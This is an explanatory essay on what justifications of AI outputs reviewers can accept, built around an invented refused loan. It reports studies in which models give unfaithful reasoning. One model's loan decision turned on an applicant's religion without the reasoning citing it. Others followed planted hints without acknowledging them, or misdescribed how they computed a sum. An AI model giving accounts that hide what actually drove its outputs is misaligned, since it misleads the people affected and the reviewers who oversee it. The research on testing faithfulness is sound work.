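# What counts as a reviewable justification for an AI system's output

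## The question and the five kinds of justification

A justification for an AI system's output is whatever someone offers a reviewer as grounds for accepting that output. Banks use AI systems to assess loan applications, public agencies use them to draft decisions, and doctors and patients ask them medical questions. Some outputs are wrong, and some of the people they affect ask for a review. The reviewer then needs something to examine besides the output. Five kinds of justification are common: the reasoning text the system wrote before it answered, a record of what went into the answer, cited sources, a list of the rules a program applied, and an account of what happened inside the neural network. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about which of these a reviewer should accept.

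*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) takes the word "reviewable" from English administrative law, which treats a public decision as a process that begins before the decision is made and continues into its effects. The paper calls for organisations to keep suitable records at each stage, so that others can review both a single decision and the process behind it.

### A refused loan

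In an invented case, Nora Lind applies to her bank for a loan to replace her car. She has a permanent job, a modest income, some debt and two missed credit card payments from last spring, when she was ill. The bank runs applications through a language model that it rents from another company. The model processes her form, her bank statements and a credit bureau's report, and outputs "decline". After receiving a short letter from the bank, Nora asks it to review the decision.

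Her bank is somewhat ahead of ordinary practice. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), written by researchers at the Bank of England but not on its behalf, notes that language models are not standard as standalone credit models and usually perform worse than established statistical models on tables of figures. They appeal to lenders because they can extract information from free text, and several studies propose combining the two kinds of model.

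A language model is a neural network, a calculation that uses billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, set during training. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network computes a score for every token that could come next, and the system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. In Tripathy and Buckmann's main experiments on mortgage applications, the model had 12 billion parameters in 48 layers, and the researchers allowed it only two answers, A for approve and B for deny. The token with the higher score was the decision, and nothing in this procedure requires the system to produce a reason.

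Reasoning models write text before they answer. That text becomes part of the input for the answer, so it can affect what the answer is. Retrieval systems search a store of documents, such as the bank's lending policy, and add the passages they find to the model's input.

This kind of reasoning text is called a chain of thought. For Nora, it might read: "Repayments would take nearly half her income, and she missed two payments within a year. Her permanent job helps but does not outweigh this, so decline." Anyone who can read a bank letter can follow this reasoning.

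A provenance record shows which data, model version, prompt, tools and people went into an output, and in what order. Nora's would show that the system received her form on a Monday morning, fetched a three-week-old credit report and the March edition of the lending policy, ran a named version of the model with the bank's standard instructions, and passed the result to an employee, who confirmed it after forty seconds. It would not give her any reasons for the result. A full record could be much longer. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists what investigators might collect after an incident, from training data to the exact text the model had as input when it answered.

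If the bank relies on cited sources, the letter includes references. The sentence about missed payments cites the bureau's report, and the one about affordability cites a section of the lending policy. Nora can open each source to check citation support, which is whether the source states or implies the sentence that cites it.

A rule trace lists the explicit rules a program used to reach its result and the facts that triggered them. For example, a rule might require a program to refuse a loan if repayments on all debts exceed the permitted share of income. Nora's repayments exceed that share, so the program refuses her loan. A language model does not work through such a list, so the bank could supply a genuine trace only if a separate rule-based program made the decision, perhaps from facts the model had extracted from her papers. But imitations are easy to produce. *Explainability and justification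 of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for a refused loan, in which low income and more than one recent default lead to a high risk score and therefore denial. A rule derived from a model's structure looks the same on the page as one merely approximated from the model's inputs and outputs, and the paper notes that either method is possible.

A mechanistic explanation describes the features inside the network that produced an output and the causal links between them. The company that built the model might report that certain patterns of activity in the middle layers track missed payments, and that Nora's refusal becomes an approval when engineers suppress them. Tripathy and Buckmann ran similar experiments on race. They created pairs of applications with the same financial details, one with a Black-associated name and the other with a White-associated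 name, and measured the average difference in the network's activity between the two. Then they added that difference to the network's activity while it processed single applications. At sensitive layers this reversed nearly all decisions, mainly in one direction, even though the model treated the two groups alike without the intervention.

### Faithful and checkable

A justification is faithful if it correctly describes the factors that caused the output. It is checkable by a given reviewer if they can test its claims with the access, skill and time they have.

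Computer scientists usually contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an account. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on keeping the two separate. They write that when a judge takes an account of a reoffending prediction to be the model's real reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful account may be the worst case. Readers cannot tell whether an account is faithful by reading it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the account would not need it. Researchers cannot observe the decision process directly either, so they use proxy tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any account is completely faithful,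 because every account simplifies. They would rather ask how faithful an account is for a particular task or kind of input.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides faithfulness into four conditions. The stated reasons must matter, so in Nora's case, replacing "she missed two payments" with its opposite would affect the decision. The refusal must depend on those reasons and not on some unstated factor. The account must include every critical cause. And the reasoning should be sound, meaning that it meets the relevant standards of logic or law. Soundness fits less well with the other conditions, and Barez and colleagues concede that it is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly and a true account of that reasoning is still faithful.

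Researchers also report a small example of a model's explanation failing to match its internal activity. They examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, as it computed 36 + 59. They found features that work like a lookup table for the rough size of the answer, alongside others that do the addition. When they asked the model how it had reached the result, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one, and did not mention the lookup.

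Whether a claim can be checked depends on the person checking it as much as on the claim. Cobbe and colleagues list several kinds of opacity that can stop a reviewer from checking a claim. Firms conceal details for commercial reasons, and readers lack the technical knowledge to use what they get. Some organisations disclose so much, or in such an awkward form, that readers can't find the relevant part.

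A justification can be checkable without being faithful. Suppose Nora's application mentioned her religion and this changed the decision, but the chain of thought mentioned only repayments and missed payments. She could check every figure against her file and find it correct, yet the account would still be unfaithful. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case in which one sentence about a loan applicant's religious affiliation changed the decision of Claude Sonnet 4, another Anthropic model. The model's reasoning never cited religion. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. The researchers caught this because they had both versions, whereas a reviewer with only one file and its chain of thought would have found nothing wrong.

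Suppose the model's maker correctly reports that a pattern of activity in the twenty-fourth layer produced Nora's refusal. That account is faithful, but Nora cannot test it without the weights, the exact input and someone trained to run the experiment. Her bank would have almost as much trouble, since it only rents the model.

Whether the bank should have refused her is a separate question. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, distinguishes four questions that people tend to confuse when they look at the record of a decision: whether the record is in proper form, whether it is specific enough to use, whether it is true to the decision, and whether the decision was right. Generic mechanical checks can settle only the first, so a false record in proper form passes all of them. For example, a correctly formatted line in Nora's record stating that an employee read her file would look the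 same whether or not anyone did. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) similarly separates the justification for a decision from its merits. It describes a program that tests the stated reasons for an eligibility decision against the statutory rules. When they conflict, the justification has failed, but the decision may still have been correct.

### Explaining an output and justifying it

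An explanation is an account of how or why the system produced the output, whether or not the output was right. If the software mistook Nora's weekly pay for her monthly pay, that error would completely explain the refusal but give nobody a reason to accept it. Tajouri and colleagues use a similar loan refusal to distinguish explanation from justification. A lender who tells the applicant that her income is below the threshold has explained the decision, but she may well ask who chose the threshold. The lender begins to justify the decision by also citing the credit policy and its aim of keeping borrowers out of debt they cannot afford.

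Philosophers similarly distinguish a motivating reason, which is what moved someone to act, from a normative reason, which is what counts in favour of the act. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, illustrate the difference with a man who gives blood because he suspects he has a blood-borne disease and knows the transfusion service will test for it. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, since he puts others at risk and could have gone to his doctor.

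Courts routinely accept this gap. Górski (2026) observes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that nobody expects to see which neurons fired while a judge was deciding a case. People expect the facts, the relevant provisions and an argument that connects them, and Górski thinks a bank should give its customers the same.

Such reasons can also cover something up. Tajouri and colleagues imagine a company whose software rejects every job applicant from outside one affluent neighbourhood, and which defends this as support for the local economy. Reasons composed to fit a decision already reached on other grounds are a post hoc rationalisation. *Follow the Norm* (2026) defends even these as audit material. It argues that those who hold an actor to account judge the explanation it gives them, not internal processes that they cannot observe.

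A justification is anything offered as grounds for accepting an output, so a bank may offer an explanation as one. The five forms differ in how far they explain the output and how far they support it. A mechanistic explanation only explains how the output was produced. Citations mainly support the output, and the cited documents may have played no part in producing it. A genuine rule trace can do both if the rules are lawful and sensible. A provenance record shows what was available to the system, but not what influenced the output. A chain of thought is harder to classify because it reads both as a report of a process and as an argument for the result.

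### Who reviews, and what they can see

Nora is one reviewer of her refusal. Others may include an official at the bank, then an auditor or regulator who examines the system, and finally a court. Each needs a different account. Cobbe and colleagues follow the political scientist Mark Bovens and treat accountability as a relation between an actor and the forum to which it must give an account, so the right kind and amount of information depends on the forum.

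These reviewers differ just as much in what they can see. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ranks the available material by its distance from the computation. The network's internal activity is closest, followed by the raw reasoning text, then a summary or filtered version that the provider releases in its place, and finally the explanation on the user's screen. Each step away from the computation can remove hesitation and backtracking that a reviewer would want to know about, or add coherence that the original lacked.

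Nora has the least access to the system. She has the final answer and the letter, and at most she can submit another application and see whether the result changes. Specialists call this black-box access because she sees only the inputs and outputs.

The official who handles her complaint can usually see the logs, the prompts, the document store and the traces of any tools the system used, but not the model's weights or training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this grey-box access and describe it as the most common kind in practice. It is typical of an organisation that deploys someone else's model.

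The sources disagree about how much access auditors and regulators get. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) assigns trusted outside auditors grey-box access and regulators either grey-box or white-box access, which extends to the model's internals. Dehghantanha and Homayoun assign outside regulators only black-box access, with anything more depending on the provider's cooperation. The accounts probably differ because the first concerns routine supervision and the second concerns an investigator arriving after an incident. For the most advanced models, Dehghantanha and Homayoun's account seems closer to the truth. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside parties can often only query the model, and even that is at the developer's discretion.

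The labels are also used inconsistently, which matters for Nora. *Frontier AI Auditing* classifies seeing the chain of thought as grey-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that black-box access sometimes includes it. So an auditor who reports a black-box audit of the bank's system may or may not have read the reasoning behind her refusal.

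A court generally works from what the parties put before it. Babic and colleagues explain that in many American appeals, the judges take the facts as the trial court found them and assess the reasons in its opinion, without trying to find out what actually led the trial judge to the decision. Commercial secrecy can limit this material further. Górski reports that in disputes under the EU's data protection law, courts have tended to settle for high-level information, such as the categories of data and the main factors, and have let companies keep source code and exact parameters secret.

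A model's maker normally keeps the weights private, though makers of open-weight models publish them. The network's activity during a single answer and the assembled text it processed exist only briefly, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that operators rarely save them. If nobody kept the exact input for Nora's application, even the maker, with all the weights, could not rerun her refusal.

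## Four views on what a justification must do

Scholars disagree about what Nora's bank must give her to justify its refusal when she asks for a review. Some want a true description of the computation behind the refusal. Others would accept any argument for refusing her that survives checking, whatever the computation was. Some computer scientists and lawyers want records of the whole process, starting with the bank's decision to buy the system. Several legal scholars want reasons from a person or institution that must answer for them. A bank could try to meet all four demands, but a document that satisfies one may be worthless under another.

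### A true description of the computation

People act on justifications, as when an engineer uses one to find a fault or an applicant uses one to decide what to contest. Barez and colleagues argue that a false account misdirects these people. They imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. If the car's chain of thought reads "no obstacles ahead", the engineers will look for a failure to detect the cyclist instead of the classification error.

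Faithfulness in their sense does not require reporting every calculation. Two lines could be enough for Nora if her income and missed payments really did decide the case.

They accept that people will keep using chains of thought, but ask anyone who presents one as an explanation to test it first and publish the result. To find out how many researchers treat reasoning text as an explanation, they collected the 1,000 most recent papers on the technique, up to June 2025, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort them. About 22% built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text describes the model's actual computation. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 made this assumption, as did three of the 13 papers from law and finance, a sample too small to show much about lending.

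Rudin (2018) takes a stricter view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Where the stakes are high, she would use only models that people can follow directly, rather than test explanations of opaque ones. Designers make a model interpretable, in her sense, by restricting its form, for example to a short list of rules or a points score. A black box is a model that is either secret or too complicated for anyone to follow. Explanations of black boxes usually come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first.

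If an interpretable imitation matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box, and it would have been interpretable all along. If the match is imperfect, the explanation is wrong in some cases. An imitation that agrees with the black box in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a person who receives a single explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

Even a model that closely matches another's outputs may not explain how the other works, because two models can reach the same outputs from different factors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that approximated COMPAS, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But COMPAS may depend on race only through factors correlated with it, such as age and criminal history.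 The sentence "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could then match the predictions but misdescribe how COMPAS calculated them. Rudin would call such accounts summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

Her alternative to COMPAS has three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm chose these rules by minimising

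error + λ × number of rules

where "error" is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong and λ is the price of adding a rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when that removes at least one percentage point of error. On data from Broward County in Florida, the three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information.

The rules are the whole calculation, so they give a defendant a faithful account that can be checked against a birth certificate and a criminal record. The long questionnaire is also prone to errors. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130), and someone who sees only the score is unlikely to notice.

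Rudin disputes the common assumption that simple models must be less accurate, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Her team gained more from models it could understand, because these exposed faults in the data that the team could then correct. She therefore suggests a legal rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, would bar organisations from deploying a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would make organisations report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. She concedes that companies earn money from secret models, and that interpretable ones take more expertise and computation to build.

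Language models are harder to replace. Barez and colleagues, who share Rudin's aim, describe experiments in which researchers forced most connections in language models to zero so that the remaining circuits were easier to trace. Such a model must be much larger than an ordinary one to be equally capable, so the method is impractical at present. The trade-off therefore seems real for free text. Nora's refusal is closer to Rudin's examples. Income, debts and missed payments fit in a table, and established statistical models usually do better than language models on that kind of data. Her bank might need a language model to read her documents, but the bank would struggle to explain why it let a language model make the decision.

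Doctors object to strict faithfulness on different grounds, arguing that an inexact explanation can still be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* (*Hastings Center Report*) argues that approximations can give users a working grasp of a black box, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches the right diagnosis by copying from similar patients in its training data and then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation misdescribes how the model reached the diagnosis, but a doctor can use it to check whether the diagnosis is right. Barez and colleagues respond that the same textbook explanation would hide a systematic error in the copying.

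That danger matters less when the reviewer has other ways to check the output. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis can order another test. Nobody can find out whether Nora would have repaid a loan she never received, so she has more reason than the doctor to insist on a true account.

### An argument that stands up to checking

If the textbook reasoning is correct, one might ask why it matters how the model arrived at the diagnosis. Philosophers of science separate the context of discovery, which is how someone came by an idea, from the context of justification, which is the defence of that idea as correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Discovery* links the terms with Hans Reichenbach's work of 1938 but traces the thought further back. Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton held that finding a result by the proper method was also evidence for it. During the nineteenth century,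 more scientists came to judge a hypothesis by testing its consequences, and many accepted that its merit does not depend on its origin, so they would test a theory that came to a chemist in a dream the same way as any other.

Richard Wasserstrom applied the distinction to legal theory, where formalists and realists were arguing about whether judges decide cases by applying rules. Under this distinction, both sides can be partly right, because a hunch may lead a judge to a result, but the published judgment must still show that the law supports that result.

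Górski applies this to credit scoring. Technical explanations belong to the context of discovery. Engineers need them to find bugs and biases, but they are of little use to customers. For example, a tool may report that a model gives income half the weight across all applicants, when credit history decided a particular customer's application. In studies by Górski and others, lawyers looked at documents in which software had highlighted the words that most influenced a classification. The lawyers were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, and did not know how to interpret the highlighting. Górski calls purely technical disclosure a "regulatory fiction" because a company can formally comply with a transparency rule without giving the customer anything to act on.

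Górski instead wants "justifiable AI", which resembles a court's use of an expert witness. Polish judges need not follow an expert's opinion. They rarely depart from it in practice, but a judgment that merely reported it would be inadequate. A bank that relies on a scoring system should likewise have to give its own arguments for its decisions. Nora could then dispute the bank's claims one by one, for example by showing that it had her income wrong or by arguing that its policy on missed payments makes an exception for illness.

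The philosopher Alex John London reached a related conclusion about medicine in 2019, with test results rather than legal argument as the justification. Doctors often know that a treatment works before they know why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have also followed plausible explanations that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, but a series of clinical trials eventually refuted this theory. When causal knowledge is this incomplete, London trusts a careful trial over a plausible explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" if there is no evidence that patients gain something to offset any loss of accuracy.

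London does not think accuracy justifies every use of a system. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and adjust. London replies that the network was right if its task was to predict who would die under normal care, and would be dangerous only if a hospital used it to decide who needs intensive care. On this view, testers should validate a system for one stated task, on several data sets and in trials against ordinary practice, and users should keep to that task.

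Rudin gives a good example of why high test scores can mislead. Researchers discovered that a neural network for reading x-rays was using the word "portable" in the images, which describes the machine, not the patient's condition. Such a network can score well and then fail at a hospital with different equipment. Testing in several settings, as London demands, would catch many of these faults, but not one that was present in every setting. Trials also measure how often a system is right, so they cannot show Nora whether the bank misread her payslip.

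A more serious weakness of Górski's standard is that a sound argument may have nothing to do with the decision it defends. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications from the case file and the output of technical explanation tools, but admits that the results may only seem convincing and may include invented facts. To address this, Górski is developing a layer of explicit rules, drawn from expert knowledge, to support the writing. Those rules could keep false statements out of Nora's letter, but they would not reveal whether the model had refused her for a reason the letter didn't give.

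The comparison with science fails here. A theory is no worse for having come from a dream, but a lender that refuses someone because of her religion wrongs her even if her debts would have been reason enough. Defenders of the argument standard can reply that the bank should test for discrimination separately, by running many pairs of applications that differ in one detail, and use the individual letter only to address the merits. This division seems workable, but defenders who accept it concede that the letter alone is not sufficient.

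### A record of the whole process

A refusal can also go wrong before the model receives anything. The bank may have bought a system designed for another kind of loan, or nobody may have asked how it would treat people who had been ill. Cobbe and colleagues argue that problems often begin with a system's purpose or with bad assumptions in its design and use. A reviewer who examines only the model will miss these problems. Researchers' focus on models may make this worse, because organisations then do not think to record anything else.

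Cobbe and colleagues model their approach to review on English administrative law. Courts there generally ask whether an official reached a decision properly rather than whether the result was right, with some exceptions, such as discrimination. An official must, for instance, consider all relevant information and disregard the rest. Cobbe and colleagues show how a reviewer could apply this rule to a machine learning system without understanding the network, by examining which factors the designers selected, which data they trained the model on, what the system received in the individual case and what it passed to the official. They want to extend this approach to private firms, but they do not propose that a bank should meet the legal standards for a ministry.

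Cobbe and colleagues also object that much research on explanation leaves the work to the people affected, assuming that they will study how the model treated them and then challenge it. Most people have little interest in machine learning, and many have no real choice about submitting to the decision. Under their scheme, Nora could let a regulator or a court review most of the file. The records would cover everything from the first plans for the system to any later investigation.

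Keeping complete records can make the important page hard to find and expose private details about everyone whose data the system processed. Cobbe and colleagues argue that organisations should instead record only information that is relevant to the reviewer, accurate, proportionate to the need and understandable to the people who will use it. But the bank must then guess years ahead what a reviewer will want, and it has a stake in which records it keeps.

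A subtler difficulty is that one piece of information can act as a proxy for another, as a postcode may for ethnicity. The file would show that the designers included postcodes, but not how the model used them. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that proxies are a particular problem for machine learning, and they accept that explanations of models can be useful. A reviewer who suspects a proxy will have to test the model as well as read the file.

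### Reasons that someone must answer for

The file on Nora's refusal would also show that an employee confirmed it after forty seconds. Several legal scholars would consider that the most important entry in the file.

Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to use a Google cloud service for rulings on unemployment benefits. The software would process the hearing transcript and documents, then provide its own analysis and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would then sign or revise the ruling. The aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes.

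Pasquale accepts that some decisions don't need a human to work out the reasons. A video of a car passing a red light is enough to explain the fine, and software may handle an application for a fishing licence if the applicant can appeal to a person. Most decisions by public bodies are not like this. For many of them, Pasquale argues, the state owes people a human being who has worked out the reasons in response to their arguments, not just a text containing reasons.

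Pasquale gives two replies to supporters who might compare tools like Nevada's to the law clerks who draft opinions for judges. One is that a clerk has some experience of the world and can grasp what losing an income would mean to the claimant, whereas generative AI only predicts the next token. The other is that some decision-makers are not allowed to leave the thinking even to a human assistant. In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, the judges held that a minister could not fulfil a duty to consider certain submissions by reading a summary of them.

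The point about next tokens is weaker than the point about duty. An argument can be sound regardless of how the text was produced, and many human officials rule on lives very unlike their own. The point about duty would hold even if the software drafted better rulings than the referees, because the law required a particular person to consider the case.

Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) carries the abstract of a paper by the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira, who makes a stronger claim about courts. De Oliveira considers giving reasons part of judicial power itself, not merely a safeguard on its use. On this view, a court may bind the parties only if a human judge "has authored and can defend" a justification for their particular case. Statistical systems cannot supply one, however accurate they are overall, because they produce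 correlations and not reasons specific to the case. Software may therefore support a judge, but the judge's own reasoning must remain the legal act.

A language model can easily write a page about the facts of one case, so the contrast between correlations and specific reasons may give De Oliveira's argument only limited support. The requirement that an author be able to defend the reasons supports it better. A losing party can attack a judge's reasons on appeal, and the judge is responsible for having given them. A model can produce more text when someone challenges its reasons, but it has no office to lose and no duty to the parties.

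Other legal scholars think machines could take part in the practice. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, give two purposes for reasons in law. The first is to make decisions legitimate, by allowing oversight and by treating the people affected as rational beings. The second is to partly make up for the public's inability to watch officials, company directors or trustees while they work. The second purpose applies to AI systems at least as well as to officials. Kolt and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to provide legally valid justifications, as the law expects of human decision-makers, including where people can no longer supervise each action directly.

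Pasquale's title describes what is missing from this proposal. Kolt and colleagues do not suggest that AI systems need legal personality, so some person or company would still have to answer for the justification, presumably the bank in Nora's case. The bank can correct her file, pay compensation or face a regulator without any employee having thought hard about her application. An institution can therefore answer for a decision with reasons that a machine wrote if answering means bearing the consequences, but not if it requires having considered the case, as Pasquale and De Oliveira believe it does.

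Their stricter requirement is hard to enforce, since a signature looks the same whether or not the referee read the file. Pasquale cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who considered "thoughtfulness audits" but doubted them because rubber-stamping is difficult to define and prove, and audits cost money. Pasquale concedes this but notes that courts in Britain and Australia already allow challenges to officials who did not exercise their own discretion. If a minister has too many cases to consider, Pasquale would appoint more ministers or have parliament share out the duty. That would be expensive, and Nevada's plan shows how strong the incentives are to spend less time on each case. A referee with five minutes for a ruling can hardly read the hearing transcript.

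### Where the views part

The four views lead to different verdicts on the loan application in which a mention of religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision but the chain of thought mentioned only debts. Barez and colleagues would reject that text as a justification because it left out a cause. By Górski's standard it might pass, if the debts did warrant a refusal under the lender's policy. A reviewer following Cobbe and colleagues would ask why information about religion reached the model at all. Pasquale also cares about what actually happened, but in a person's mind, so even a perfect account of the network would not excuse an official who never considered the application. Whether a justification must accurately describe the computation therefore depends partly on whether one regards the computation as the decision.

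They also disagree about who must be able to check a justification. Anyone can apply Rudin's three rules by hand. Górski has the customer and the supervisory authority in mind, and De Oliveira the losing party in a court case. London relies on trials and validation studies, which a hospital or a regulator can assess but most patients cannot. Cobbe and colleagues see no reason why the public should have to evaluate models. A bank could satisfy its regulator without giving Nora anything she can use.

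Much of the legal argument rests on how the law treats human reasons, but scholars draw opposite conclusions from it. Górski, like Kolt and colleagues, would hold AI systems to roughly the standard the law sets for people. Pasquale and De Oliveira conclude from the same practice that, for many decisions, only people can meet that standard. Barez and colleagues doubt that the law's tolerance for human rationalisation should extend to models, partly because researchers are allowed to inspect a network's activity but not a person's thoughts. This disagreement can't be settled until it is clear whether the law requires officials to give their actual reasons or only adequate ones.

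Finally, they differ over whether a justification helps a reviewer notice that an output is wrong. The defence of approximate explanations in *Hastings Center Report* lists better accuracy as one of their benefits. Barez and colleagues worry that fluent reasoning makes readers trust a wrong answer, and Pasquale fears that overworked referees will sign whatever sounds plausible. Rudin adds that when a model and its explanation are both faulty, an engineer has two things to repair. Settling this disagreement requires an experiment rather than philosophical argument. Researchers could give reviewers a mixture of right and wrong outputs, attach justifications to some of them, and count the errors the reviewers catch.

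## Does a chain of thought report what produced the answer?

Nora's bank could send her the model's chain of thought to explain the refusal. Researchers test whether a chain of thought shows why a model gave its answer by changing something in the model's input or reasoning and checking whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies.

Barez and colleagues give four conditions for a faithful chain of thought: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. In their example, a model calculates the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It finds that the third side is 13 cm and adds the sides to get 30 cm. The step that gives 13 cm is causally relevant if changing that figure would have changed the answer. If the question also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model answers 32 without mentioning that line, the answer no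 longer causally depends on the working. The text is also incomplete because it omits what decided the answer, and unsound because the sum is wrong.

### Planting a hint

Researchers often test for faithfulness by planting a hint like that false line. They ask the model a question, record the answer, and then ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the answer switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and a complete account would have to mention it. The researchers check whether the chain of thought does so and calculate

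acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all changed answers

Suppose Nora's bank ran 1,000 old applications through its model twice, the second time with a note that the branch manager expected a refusal. If 200 approvals became refusals and the reasoning acknowledged the note in 60 of them, the acknowledgement rate would be 60 ÷ 200, or 30%. The other 140 customers would receive reasons that left out what had changed the decision. The test can't show whether the note also influenced applications the model refused both times.

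Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples in which the correct option always had the same letter, then asked a new question. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning and wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

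Those models predate the ones that developers train to reason at length. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two of these newer models, using six types of hint in multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a reviewer should not assume that a long explanation is complete.

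*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models from nine families. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of Chen's six types, for a total of 41,832 answers. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the runs that contained one, or about 29%. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to the user's opinion 53.9% of the time, and the least acknowledged type 35.5% of the time.

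The content of a hint can make an even larger difference to whether a model acknowledges it. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A bank that wants to know whether its model mentions what influences it would therefore have to test that model with the kinds of information found in loan files.

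The measured rate of acknowledgement also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about the user's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Small differences between published rates may therefore be due to the classification method rather than the models.

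### Editing the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning instead of the question. They cut a finished chain of thought short or inserted a mistake, then had the model answer from the altered text. If the answer stays the same with half the reasoning gone, the model probably did not need that half. In Nora's case, a tester might change "nearly half her income" to "a twentieth of her income". If the model still declined, the size of her repayments was probably not the reason.

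The researchers also reworded the model's reasoning without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording must have carried information that an ordinary reader would miss.

According to Young's summary of the results, the answer depended on the chain of thought much more in some tasks than in others. A bank therefore can't rely on results from science questions to learn how its model handles loans.

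The answer may also stay the same because the model noticed the inserted mistake and corrected it without writing so. Before their work on religion and loans, Arcuschin and colleagues found in a 2025 study that models also silently correct their own mistakes. In the triangle example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the third side as 16 cm, but a few lines later adds 13 cm to the other two sides. Following the written steps would give the wrong answer, so the model must have got the right one some other way. On hard competition problems, models sometimes made nonsensical leaps and still reached the correct solution.

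Nobody had planted a hint in these cases, so unfaithful reasoning also occurs outside artificial tests. These cases are easier for an outsider to catch because the inconsistency is visible in the text.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes both kinds of test in one mathematical framework. It sets three requirements, where P is the prompt, C is the chain of thought and A is the answer. C is sufficient if H(A | C), the uncertainty about A given C, is low. Someone who had read only Nora's chain of thought could then predict the refusal. C is complete if I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, which means that the prompt would give this reader almost no further information about the answer. C is necessary if changing it changes A.

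These requirements concern whether information passes through the text, not whether the text describes it truthfully. A chain of thought that ends "so decline" automatically meets the first two, because it leaves no uncertainty about the answer for the prompt to remove. The model whose loan decision depended on religion might meet all three, since its answer matched its reasoning each time. Religion could have affected the answer through the text without being mentioned there.

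Jia and colleagues checked their measures on two models, using science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four other language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Most of the reported measures ranked the two models in the same order, but one measure of necessity reversed that order. The measures they trust most require access to the network's weights, which Nora's bank does not have.

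### Testing the stated factors

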